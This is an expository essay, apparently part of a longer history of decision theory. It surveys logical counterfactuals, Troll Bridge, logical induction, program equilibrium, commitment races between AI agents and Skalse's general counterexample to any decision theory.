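Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging depends on a coin that might have landed the other way. His *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which could not have been different. An even digit counts as tails and an odd one as heads. Omega says the digit is 8, so it asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay the $100 if the digit were even.

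In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Slepnev argues for paying by imagining an AI that writes its own successor. The original AI can't calculate the relevant digit, but its successor will be able to, and the original will receive whatever the successor earns. The original must decide whether the successor should pay if asked. Writing one that pays is a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the original thinks these equally likely, the bet is worth $4,950, so it writes a successor that pays. An AI that would refuse in the same situation has a reason to write a successor that reasons differently.

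This is a strong argument for designing a machine that pays, but like the argument about the coin, it doesn't show that someone who already knows the digit should pay. A commenter on Slepnev's post also points out a new difficulty. If the digit is in fact odd, Omega has to work out what you would have done after checking that it was even, but no correct check could have shown that. Omega could imagine that you had miscalculated, but that is a different question, and you might behave differently if you suspected that your arithmetic was unreliable.

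*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes an attempt to assign credences to impossible statements. The method scores complete mathematical theories, including inconsistent ones, by the probability that each satisfies a randomly chosen consistency requirement. A statement gets the score of the highest-scoring theory that contains it, so "The digit is odd" can score fairly high even though it is false. But Omega also needs to know what the agent would do if the digit were odd and what it would do if the digit were even, and the scores do not show this.

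An updateless agent also has to decide how much logic to treat as unknown. Suppose Omega used the parity of 2 + 2 as its coin. An agent that chose its policy before learning any arithmetic might agree to pay $100 here too, but it couldn't calculate that its policy was worth $4,950, or even recognise its own program in the predictor. An agent that instead waits until it has calculated everything will know the digit and refuse to pay.

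One compromise is for the agent to do a limited amount of reasoning, choose a policy, and then follow that policy whatever it proves later. With a suitable limit, it can understand the Agent Simulates Predictor problem without yet knowing the forecast. This is sensible, but it replaces the original question with the question of where to set the limit. The right limit depends on how difficult each calculation is, and a predictor can choose the calculation. The agent must also choose, while it is less capable, how to respond to situations it will understand only later. Even with two actions and 20 possible observations, it has more than a million policies to compare.

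The structure of these problems is less contrived than it looks. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card. That policy costs her 50 cents on average, while always hiding the card costs her only 25. To keep her secret when her card is high, she has to accept a 25-cent loss when it is low. Someone who wants to hide the result of a calculation faces the same kind of tradeoff.

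### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski described the Troll Bridge problem in 2019 and credited its results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Crossing safely is worth 10, and staying is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. In the simplest version, crossing for a dumb reason means crossing while Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent. The agent looks for proofs of what each action leads to, takes the action with the highest provable payoff, and stays if it finds none.

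Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". Reasoning in PA, the agent can argue as follows:

1. Suppose that X is provable, and suppose also that the agent crosses.
2. Given its program, it must have found a proof that crossing pays at least as well as staying.
3. Together with the proof of X, this implies that the agent doesn't cross.
4. But it does cross, and PA can prove this by tracing the program. So PA is inconsistent.
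5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge.
6. This shows that if X is provable, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable.

The agent proves that crossing yields −10 and staying yields 0, so it stays. Staying is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, because PA can't prove its own consistency and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up seems wrong.

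In a second version, this certainty leads to a clearly bad choice. The agent uses probabilities, gives credence 0 to anything it can refute, and follows a chicken rule: if its credence that it will cross is 0, it crosses. Otherwise it takes the option with the higher expected utility, and stays if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the chicken rule made the agent cross. Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to an explosion. Then crossing has the lower expected utility, so only the chicken rule could make the agent cross, and the bridge would blow up if it did. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing leads to an explosion. The agent is certain of this, so it stays even if an explosion would lower its utility by only a millionth of a unit and a safe crossing would raise it by 10.

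The agent could defend its reasoning by saying, "If I crossed, I must have proved that crossing was a good idea, and so that my own axioms were consistent. But only an inconsistent system proves that." This partly explains the reasoning in the first version, but not in the second, where the agent could cross without proving that it was safe. Demski compares the mistake with that of a chess player who refuses to sacrifice a queen for a forced checkmate, reasoning that only bad players sacrifice queens and a bad player would bungle the checkmate. He also compares it with the smoking lesion, because the agent avoids a harmless act that would be evidence of an internal defect.

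The problem puts the chicken rule in an awkward position. Without the rule, spurious proofs can make an agent take the $5. With it, a similar argument keeps the agent off the bridge. Random exploration doesn't help either, because the troll can count a random crossing as a dumb one. (An agent that learns from rewards without doing any logic can simply start out optimistic and keep crossing.)

Stephen Casper discusses a possible repair in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020). The agent commits to defying any proof of this kind. If it would cross despite such a proof, step 2 no longer follows, so the proof doesn't exist. This handles the troll as described, but the agent must recognise which proofs to defy without ignoring genuine warnings that a bridge is unsafe. A troll that knew about the commitment could also treat acting on it as a dumb reason to cross.

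### A market in unproved statements

Garrabrant and colleagues offer a general method, which they call logical induction, for assigning credences to unproved mathematical statements. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's credence in the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Each day, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved theorems, and simple programs trade against the agent.

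The agent is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited sum. ("Polynomial time" means the running time does not grow too fast as the days go by.) This weakens the traditional requirement that nobody be able to sell a rational agent a set of bets that is sure to lose, because it excludes only bets that a reasonably quick program can find.

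Suppose the agent prices a statement at 40 cents and its negation at 50 cents. A trader that understands neither can buy both for 90 cents, and one of them will pay $1 if the theorem prover ever settles the question. If the agent kept making such mistakes, the trader would grow rich, so the agent has to correct its prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, applies this argument to any pattern in logic that a quick program can identify. If late digits of pi are hard to predict, the agent learns to give each one about a 10% probability of being a 7. If every statement in an easily generated series is provable, the agent learns to expect this, often long before it has seen the individual proofs.

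The method can also price statements about its own prices. One such statement is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could suddenly switch from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, which guarantees that a stable price exists.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an ordinary program can do all this, but the program is far too slow to be useful, and nobody can say in advance how long it will take to reach good credences. They describe the method as a partial solution and never claimed to have a decision procedure.

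Betting on statements that no calculation will ever settle raises a further problem. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, from 2024, gives the example "there is a number at least as large as every number". This is false, yet it is true of the numbers up to any limit. A trader who checked ever larger ranges and raised the price each time would therefore go wrong. A bet on the 10,000th digit of pi avoids this problem because a finite calculation can settle it. The simplest version of Troll Bridge still has the problem, because the payoff for crossing depends on whether PA is consistent, and if it is, no search for a contradiction ever ends.

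### Why logical induction did not yield a decision theory

An obvious proposal is to let a logical inductor estimate the payoff of each action, then take the action with the highest estimate. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant shows that such an agent can still take the $5 instead of the $10. Suppose a trader starts with most of the market's money and bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. This bet lowers the market's estimate for taking the $10, so the agent takes the $5. The bet is then cancelled because its condition was false, and the trader can make it again the next day without having lost anything. The market corrects mistaken estimates by making the traders behind them lose money, but this trader would lose money only if the agent took the $10, which the low estimate prevents.

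A commenter pointed out that an inductor would choose correctly in this example if it gave full credence to everything already proved and kept its credences logically consistent in simple ways. But Garrabrant wanted a method for harder problems, in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience.

Making the agent explore at random forces the trader to pay, and the agent learns to take the $10 nearly every time. But exploration fails in problems with a predictor. Suppose the agent receives the note it takes, plus $100 multiplied by a predictor's credence that it will take the $5. The predictor knows no more than the agent does and can't tell when the agent will explore. If the agent takes the $5 in 99% of rounds, it gets $5 + $99 = $104 in those rounds. When it explores and takes the $10, it gets $10 + $99 = $109. It learns that the $10 is worth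 more, switches to taking it 99% of the time, and then gets $10 + $1 = $11 in most rounds. The exploratory rounds accurately measured only the payoff from taking the $10 when the predictor didn't expect it.

The second obstacle is that a logical inductor can't easily be updateless. Garrabrant describes an agent that chooses between $5 and $10 and knows a bit, 0 or 1, which a much more powerful predictor doesn't know. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward provided the predictor thinks it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1. But when the bit is 0, the large reward isn't available, so the agent takes the $10. When the bit is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done on 0, so it takes the $10 then too. An updateless agent would go back to the credences it had before it learned the bit. A logical inductor's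 credences don't come from conditioning a fixed set of initial credences, so it has no suitable earlier credences to go back to.

Logical induction doesn't settle what follows from an impossibility, either. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say what would be true if Fermat's last theorem were false. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, anything can be derived from its being false. A logical inductor may have had reasonable conditional credences before the proof, but Garrabrant and colleagues can't guarantee that it did. In the long run it gives the theorem's falsehood a credence of 0, so conditioning on that falsehood runs into the old problem of dividing by zero.

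Demski claims that a logical inductor that explores at random would also fail at Troll Bridge. It might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the Löbian proof and stop. He left out the details of the argument, and some readers doubt it. One objection is that an agent with limited resources can prove only finitely many things, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. The bounded version of Löb's theorem weakens this objection, but it doesn't by itself show how a market of traders would behave, especially if a trader that favoured crossing started with most of the money.

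*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes a way to evaluate actions that have probability 0. The agent has credences over "universes", hypotheses that cover both its own behaviour and its surroundings. If the actual universe rules out an action, the agent evaluates that action by supposing that it is in a different universe where it takes the action. A separate set of initial credences determines which universe. This can preserve the connection between similar agents' actions, because a twin may also act differently in the other universe. With suitable credences, mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium.

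The agent therefore never has to divide by zero or suppose a contradiction. But the other universes need not be sensible. An agent whose initial credences favoured universes in which the $10 note is worthless would still take the $5, and since it would never take the $10, it would never learn whether the note was worthless.

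## Agents that predict and bargain with one another

Most of the predictors discussed so far follow a fixed rule, such as filling a box if they foresee one-boxing. An agent with its own aims chooses its rule, and may base that choice on what it expects others to do. Two such agents may also be unable to both predict each other well. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, Gibbard (1992) imagines two robots playing ampeh, a Ghanaian game in which two players jump and each lands on one foot. One robot wins if the feet match, and the other wins if they differ. Each can read the other's program, and neither can randomise. If both could predict each other in time, one would make the feet match and the other would make them differ, which can't both happen. So at least one robot can't work out in time what the other will do, even though it can read the other's whole program.

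These robots have opposed interests. Agents whose interests overlap can gain a lot from reading each other.

### Programs that cooperate

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, the preprint of his 2019 paper, uses a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs to the row player:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
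| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, whatever the other does. Each player needs to say "I will cooperate if you will", and the other has to be able to check it. An unconditional promise to cooperate doesn't help, since it only makes it safe to defect against the player who made it.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate and get 2 each. If one player submits a different program, the other program defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

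Cooperation is fragile when each program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If one player adds a comment to the code, or writes in Python while the other writes in C++, the programs defect against each other. A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does, but two programs that do this will simulate each other forever.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that use proofs to decide whether to cooperate. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a defector. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Critch had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict this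 result, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds a proof and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then so is each half, and by step 1 both are true.
3. PA can prove step 2, because it follows from the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, which the previous section explained, PA therefore proves "A and B".
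5. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

Löb's theorem, which explained why an agent took $5 instead of $10, also explains how two FairBots can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and get 2 each instead of the 1 each they would get if both defected. The two programs don't have to be identical. FairBots written in different languages cooperate, as do some that use different axioms.

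FairBot also cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, although it would get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore built PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. For this second proof it uses PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent. Without that assumption, PA cannot rule out that FairBot will find a bogus proof that the defector cooperates, and so cooperate with it. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the unconditional cooperator.

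Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that programs with limited proof searches can also cooperate in this way, provided the limits are high enough. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) returned to simulation and found a way to stop the regress. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against this program and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, the nested simulations continue until one cooperates immediately. Every layer above copies that move, so both programs cooperate. An unconditional defector averages 1 + 2ε against this program, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if ε is below one half. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

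*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* shows that a bounded FairBot defects against its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. The mirror image cooperates and gets nothing. This holds in a proof system that treats the two actions alike, so that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns every proof into another of the same length. The swap also turns each program into the other, so the two must act differently, and FairBot never cooperates with a defector. In December 2026, transhumanist_atom_understander objected in *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* that FairBot would cooperate with everybody if PA were inconsistent, since PA would then prove anything. The post describes a variant that searches at the same time for proofs of two conditions, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and acts on the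 first proof it finds. This variant also cooperates with itself, but its inventor found the conditions by brute force and offers no rationale for them.

### What the cooperation depends on

Critch concludes that causal decision theory (CDT) is inadequate for agents that read each other's code. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, replies that a follower of CDT can submit a FairBot, because choosing that program causes the other program to cooperate. DiGiovanni is right about the person who chooses the program, but suppose the program itself deliberates after the other has read it. Cooperating would then cause nothing good, so a program that followed CDT would defect, and the other program would have predicted this. The program faces the same problem as the hitchhiker, except that the agent predicting its choice faces that problem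 too.

Cooperation also requires that cheating be visible. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion* considers players who see only part of each other's programs. If each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other but acts differently, then pure program equilibria produce only equilibrium outcomes of the original game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

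*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces each player's program with an adjustable number. Each player's probability of cooperating rises with its own number and, γ times as strongly, with the other player's. Each player repeatedly adjusts its own number to raise its own payoff. With Critch's payoffs, and starting from even odds, a player who raises its number loses 1 for each unit by which its own probability of cooperating rises, and gains 2 for each unit by which the other's does. Selfish learning therefore moves towards cooperation at first if γ is more than 1/2. When the players also had to learn how much to depend on each other, and started from no dependence at all, they didn't reliably learn to cooperate.

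Tennenholtz proved that any achievable set of payoffs can result from a program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what the others can't prevent it from getting. In the prisoner's dilemma, this allows mutual cooperation, which both players prefer to mutual defection. But when players are dividing something, each prefers a different equilibrium, and they can't settle which to choose just by reading each other's code.

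### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents in this position will rush to bind themselves. His main illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Suppose the payoffs are:

| | Other swerves | Other drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −10 |
| Drive straight | 10 | −100 |

A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel leaves the other with a choice between −10 and −100, so the other swerves. Now suppose each driver can either commit to driving straight before learning anything about the other, or wait and respond to what the other has done. If neither commits, both swerve. Let q be a driver's credence that the other will commit. Then

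committing is worth 10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q
waiting is worth −10q

and committing is better whenever q is below 0.1. Two drivers who each think there is a 5% chance that the other will commit value committing at 4.5 and waiting at −0.5. So both commit, and each loses 100.

"Before" here refers to how much an agent knew about the other when it decided, not to clock time. An agent that merely thinks about its opponent for long enough may work out that the opponent has committed, and will then want to give way. It therefore has a reason to commit before thinking very hard, when it is most likely to choose badly.

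Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making many commitments at once. An updateless driver whose initial credence was 5% had as its best policy to drive straight whatever it saw. When it sees the other driver's steering wheel fly out of the window, it still drives straight and loses 100 instead of 10. An agent who takes Left in Bomb can defend its policy by pointing out that the loss almost never happens, but two of these drivers crash every time they meet.

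In 1992 Gibbard had already criticised the rule of choosing whatever strategy would do best if one's opponent foresaw it and responded, because in a game of Chicken it makes both drivers go straight and crash. He thought the rule confuses two conditionals. "If I am going to drive straight, she expects me to" may well be true of rational players who understand each other, but it doesn't follow that if I were to drive straight, she would have expected it. Gibbard compares someone who is slow but reliable at arithmetic and has won prizes of $58 and $67, which he can collect only by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice form. Since he is always right, if he is going to mark $130, then the total is $130. But this gives him no reason to mark $130, because marking it wouldn't change the total, which is $125.

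A defender of FDT can answer that the second conditional is true when the other driver's forecast really depends on one's own decision function. That seems a fair reply to Gibbard, but the drivers can still crash. Each may believe that the other will predict and respond, and in a race both have a motive to avoid doing so themselves.

### Slightly different ideas of fairness

Kokotajlo worries about AIs that modify themselves to punish bullies and then turn out to disagree about what bullying is. One AI might regard any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution allots as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution picks the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

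Suppose B can get up to 100 as long as A gets no more than 50, and each unit A gets beyond that reduces B's maximum by two. The Nash solution gives A 50 and B 100. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 67 each. If A has committed to fight unless it gets 67, and B unless it gets 100, they will fight even though each demands only what a respectable theory of fairness gives it.

Kokotajlo grants that both sides would be better off if both thought longer before committing, but each still gains by committing while the other is thinking. He also expects the problem to be worse for AIs than for people, because people find it hard to bind themselves for life on a whim, while an AI might only have to change its code.

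A cleverer proposal is to demand a fair share and refuse unfair offers just often enough that the other side gains nothing by making them. If the fair split of 100 is 50 each and the other side demands 60, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the demand earns them less than 50 on average. This deters anyone who knows your policy before making a demand. DiGiovanni objects that the other side may have settled on 60 without knowing your policy, and for the same reason you adopted yours without waiting to see theirs, which was to avoid being exploited. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can verify what the other has done.

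Yudkowsky has suggested that each side list the deal it considers fair, followed by deals that are progressively worse for both, and that they settle where the lists meet. A side never gains by claiming more, because each step down the list lowers the payoff of the side that proposes it more than the other's. DiGiovanni grants this, but points out that a side which expects its opponent to back down may refuse to take part, for fear that the opponent will ask for more once fighting is ruled out.

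### Does being updateless help?

Some people hope that updateless agents won't need to race to commit first, since they can decide later to do whatever a wiser version of their past self would have committed to. DiGiovanni accepts that this would prevent obvious mistakes, such as fighting because an agent hadn't thought of a compromise it would have accepted. But two updateless agents will both refuse to let their demands depend on each other's, because doing so would weaken their position. They are then playing Chicken without responding to each other's choices. Each drives straight if its initial credences favour doing so, and since those credences may differ, both may drive straight.

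In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Yudkowsky objects that an updateless agent need not be afraid to learn anything, since it reacts to news the way its past self would have wanted. The post's author agrees, but says that the past self still has to decide which actions should depend on which news. Others can exploit the agent if its actions depend on too much, and it crashes if they depend on too little. The right balance depends on the agent's beliefs about everybody else, and nobody has shown that intelligent agents would start with similar beliefs. This point seems decisive to me, since with the numbers above, the best choice at q = 0.05 is the opposite of the best choice at q = 0.15.

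Another commenter proposes that agents ignore what they observe but act on everything they compute, so that thinking never hurts them. Such agents refuse to pay in the mugging over a digit of pi. The author replies that an agent that gives up this advantage can't count on others to do the same. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, from April 2025, proposed that agents not simulate each other until they had committed. Its author reported a potentially fatal flaw within days, and now hopes only to keep small overlaps between agents' demands from becoming disasters.

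### Making the crash cheaper

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose renegotiation programs in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). These programs keep whatever demands the players would have made anyway. If the demands clash and both programs name the same outcome that is better for both players than fighting, the programs choose that outcome. The players don't have to agree on what is fair, and under certain assumptions neither ends up worse off than if it had given in to the other's demand.

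In Chicken, this would replace −100 with −10 for two drivers who have both committed, which is a large gain if they were going to crash. But it also makes committing more attractive. Committing is now worth 10(1 − q) − 10q, or 10 − 20q, while waiting is still worth −10q, so committing is better at every q below 1. Two drivers who would have waited for fear of a crash, and got 0 each, now both commit and get −10 each. The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this problem and expects agents to join such a scheme only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. It lists how to guarantee that as an open question.

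### A thousand volunteers

Identical agents have no reason to race, but they can still fail to coordinate. In November 2026, loops published the volunteer's dilemma discussed in the section on FDT. At least one of a thousand identical agents must pay $1 for the rest to get $1 million each. Without serial numbers or a source of randomness, the agents must all make the same choice. If they all volunteer, each loses $1, so none of them volunteers and they all get nothing.

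If the agents have serial numbers, a policy such as "only number 1 volunteers" earns them almost $999,000 each on average, but only if they all pick the same number. As with Dai's numbered copies, agents that run exactly the same program will pick the same one.

Since FDT has no rule for breaking the tie, two agents can both follow it correctly and pick different volunteers. Suppose each of the thousand agents picks a volunteer in its own way, so that the picks are effectively random. Each then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking itself. About 37% of the time nobody volunteers, and the average payoff falls to about $631,000. If the agents could randomize, they would do better to ignore the numbers and each volunteer with a probability of about 0.7%, which earns an average of $992,000. A commenter on the post asks whether a good theory needs to break ties at all, when it could leave that to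 a coin. Using a coin costs identical agents about $7,000 each, but it could be well worth that when agents may break ties differently.

A convention such as "the lowest number volunteers" would also solve the problem, but the expected utilities don't favour it over "the highest number volunteers". The agents, or the people who build them, have to choose one before anyone learns their number. As loops points out, an agent that already knows the tie would be broken against it would not want to adopt FDT. Number 1, for example, would prefer that the highest number volunteered.

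## Whether every decision theory has a counterexample

A rule for breaking ties would fix the volunteer's dilemma, and many of the theories in this history began as repairs of earlier ones. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, argues that the repairs will never end, and gives a recipe for constructing, for any theory, a problem in which its followers do worse than someone else.

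### Two boxes built around a theory

Let X be any decision theory. An agent may take one of two boxes, but not both. The transparent box holds $1,000. Before the agent chooses, someone works out whether X permits taking the opaque box in this problem, then puts $2,000 in it if X forbids taking it and nothing if X permits it. The agent knows this.

| What X permits | Opaque box holds | Followers of X get | A theory that does better | Its followers get |
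|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | take the opaque box | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | take the transparent box | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $0 or $1,000 | take the transparent box | $1,000 |
| Only taking the opaque box with probability p, between 0 and 1 | $0 | $1,000(1 − p) on average | take the transparent box | $1,000 |

In the third row, a follower of X who happens to take the transparent box does as well as anyone. (Skalse describes the lucky follower as finding $2,000 in the opaque box, which his own rule excludes, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Skalse argues that following X doesn't guarantee this result. One could amend X by adding "and in this problem, take the transparent box", but that creates a new theory, and someone can fill a new pair of boxes according to what it permits. If a theory's advice depends on the agent's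 initial credences, the person filling the box can take those into account too.

Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option, so a rule that permits only ratifiable options already fails. CDT may fail as well. Suppose its follower can work out what CDT permits, and therefore what the opaque box holds. If CDT permits taking the box, the box is empty, so CDT forbids taking it. If CDT forbids taking the box, the box holds $2,000, so CDT requires taking it. EDT faces the same contradiction, because someone who already knows the contents learns nothing about them from her choice. Neither theory then gives a consistent verdict that anyone could use to decide what goes in the box.

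A follower of CDT who hasn't worked this out can have some credence q that the opaque box is full. CDT then permits her to take it if 2,000q is at least 1,000, which means q is at least one half. In that case the box is empty. If q is less than one half, the box is full and she leaves it behind.

FDT does have a verdict, which is to take the transparent box. Its follower reasons that if her decision function had returned "opaque", the opaque box would have been empty. She gets $1,000, even though she can know all along that the opaque box holds $2,000. MacAskill's objection to taking Left in Bomb applies here too, although she loses only $1,000 by following the theory.

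Two-boxers can't use their usual defence against Skalse's problem. They say that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem had more money in front of them, but the boxes in Skalse's problem hold the same amounts whoever is choosing. The person filling the box also only has to work out what decision theory X permits, rather than predict the agent. Working this out must be possible if people can follow X at all.

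### Fair problems

The obvious reply is that the boxes are rigged against X, as some problems clearly are against particular theories. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. It does very well if a predictor rewards exactly the people who follow it, but nobody thinks this counts in its favour. They also set aside problems that reward people for what they would do in some other problem, such as one that gives a prize to anyone who would take both of Newcomb's boxes. They conclude that no theory can beat all others in every setting.

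They say that FDT appears superior to EDT and CDT across all problems they call fair, meaning those in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. They also say they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

Newcomb's problem passes this test, since the predictor responds to whether people take one box and not to their reasons. It passes less clearly if the predictor sometimes errs. A one-boxer it misjudges gets nothing for the same act that makes other people rich, so the act determines only the odds of each payoff.

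Whether the version with transparent boxes is fair depends on what "behaves" means. Under Drescher's rule, a predictor fills the large box only if the agent would leave the $1,000 behind whether the large box looked full or empty. Suppose the predictor is perfect. One agent would always leave the $1,000, and another would leave it only on seeing an empty box. Both leave it, but the first gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing. The problem is therefore fair only if an agent's behaviour includes what she would have done had she seen something else. Yudkowsky and Soares need this broad reading, because transparent boxes are among the cases in which FDT earns more than EDT. A causalist can reasonably reject it on the grounds that she is being judged for something she never did, so choosing either reading favours one side of the dispute.

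Skalse's problem is fair by the letter of the definition, on either reading, because everyone who takes the opaque box gets the same amount, whatever theory they follow and whatever they would have done in other situations. Yet if the boxes are designed around FDT, an FDT follower gets $1,000, while a causalist works out that the opaque box is full and takes $2,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares came close to this example in a footnote, where they imagine someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. They call this unfair to the FDT agent, and suggest comparing her result with what a causalist would get if the game used a copy of him instead. They say it is unclear how to translate problems this way in general.

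The translation is easy for Skalse's boxes, because one can put each agent in front of boxes built around her own theory. The table shows that nobody can then get more than $1,000, and that a theory permitting only the transparent box always gets that amount. FDT no longer loses, but the two agents now face different boxes, and showing that this is the right comparison takes further argument. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would like a simple formal criterion of fairness, but they don't have one.

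### A result for agents that search for proofs

Fairness can be defined exactly for the proof-searching agents described in the section on logical uncertainty. A problem is extensional if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. The updateless agent from that section looks for proofs about the best outcomes first. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that, on any provably extensional problem, this agent does at least as well as a given rival, provided the agent's axioms can prove what the rival does and gets.

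The reasoning is short. Suppose the rival takes action a and gets outcome o.

1. The agent's axioms prove that the rival takes a and gets o.
2. They also prove that anyone who takes the same action gets the same outcome, so they prove "if I take a, I get o".
3. The agent therefore finds a proof for o, unless it has already found one for something at least as good.
4. It takes the action that its proof mentions. If its axioms are true, it gets the outcome that the proof promised.

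This is consistent with Skalse, despite the apparent contradiction. If someone builds the boxes around an agent with weak axioms, an agent with stronger axioms can prove which box that agent leaves and take the $2,000. But the stronger agent will do worse than some other agent on boxes built around its own program. For every fair problem of this kind, some version of the theory does as well as possible, but no single version does so on all of them.

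The exact definition of fairness also excludes some familiar cases. Suppose Newcomb's predictor fills the box only if it can prove that the agent will take one box. Two agents might both take one box but get different amounts, because the predictor can prove this about only one of them. This version of Newcomb's problem isn't extensional, so the result doesn't cover it.

### Whether the rivals face the same problem

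Skalse considers a second reply, that a follower of X and a follower of a rival theory Y are not really facing the same decision. He distinguishes three ways two decisions can be equivalent. They are physically equivalent if they have the same states and options, with the same consequences and utilities. They are experientially equivalent if the agents facing them have observed the same things. They are epistemically equivalent if the agents have the same credence in every proposition.

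In Skalse's problem, the two agents' decisions are equivalent in the first two ways but not the third. Each agent knows which theory she follows, so the two have different credences about what they will do and about what the opaque box holds given each choice. If only epistemically equivalent decisions count as the same problem, nobody has shown that Y beats X on any problem.

This reply proves too much. An evidentialist and a causalist who face Newcomb's problem and know their own theories can predict their own choices and infer what is probably in the box. They too have different credences, so on this view they face different problems, and it makes no sense to ask which of them did better. The question makes sense only for people who can't predict their own choices. Accepting this reply therefore means giving up most of the comparisons that philosophers have used since 1969 to argue for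 one theory over another, including the whole case for FDT.

The third reply is that X does earn less but still chooses correctly. Winning the lottery doesn't show that buying the ticket was rational, so earning more doesn't always mean choosing better. Skalse points out that the comparison is imperfect, because the lottery player doesn't know which ticket will win, whereas the agent's information here logically implies what the box holds. A better argument for the same conclusion is that X's followers get $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one, so it seems right for X to recommend the transparent box.

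Y poses a difficulty because its followers take the opaque box and get $2,000, and nobody would call that a mistake. So two people with the same options and the same evidence about the boxes ought to choose differently, merely because they follow different theories. Skalse doesn't see how to make sense of this, and suspects it amounts to saying that they face different problems. A follower of FDT may find it less strange, since she already thinks that what an agent should do depends on which other processes compute the agent's decision function. A causalist can't use the third reply, because it involves judging a recommendation by supposing that the contents of a closed box would have been different.

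### An agent that expects to choose badly

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proves a related result about a single agent, without comparing it to a rival. He divides the agent, Alice, into Emma, who forms credences by the ordinary laws of probability, and Dan, who makes the decisions. Emma calls a decision bad if some alternative has a higher expected reward given that Dan takes it, which is how EDT compares options. Hoang assumes that Emma gives every option positive probability, because evaluating an option with zero probability would require dividing by zero.

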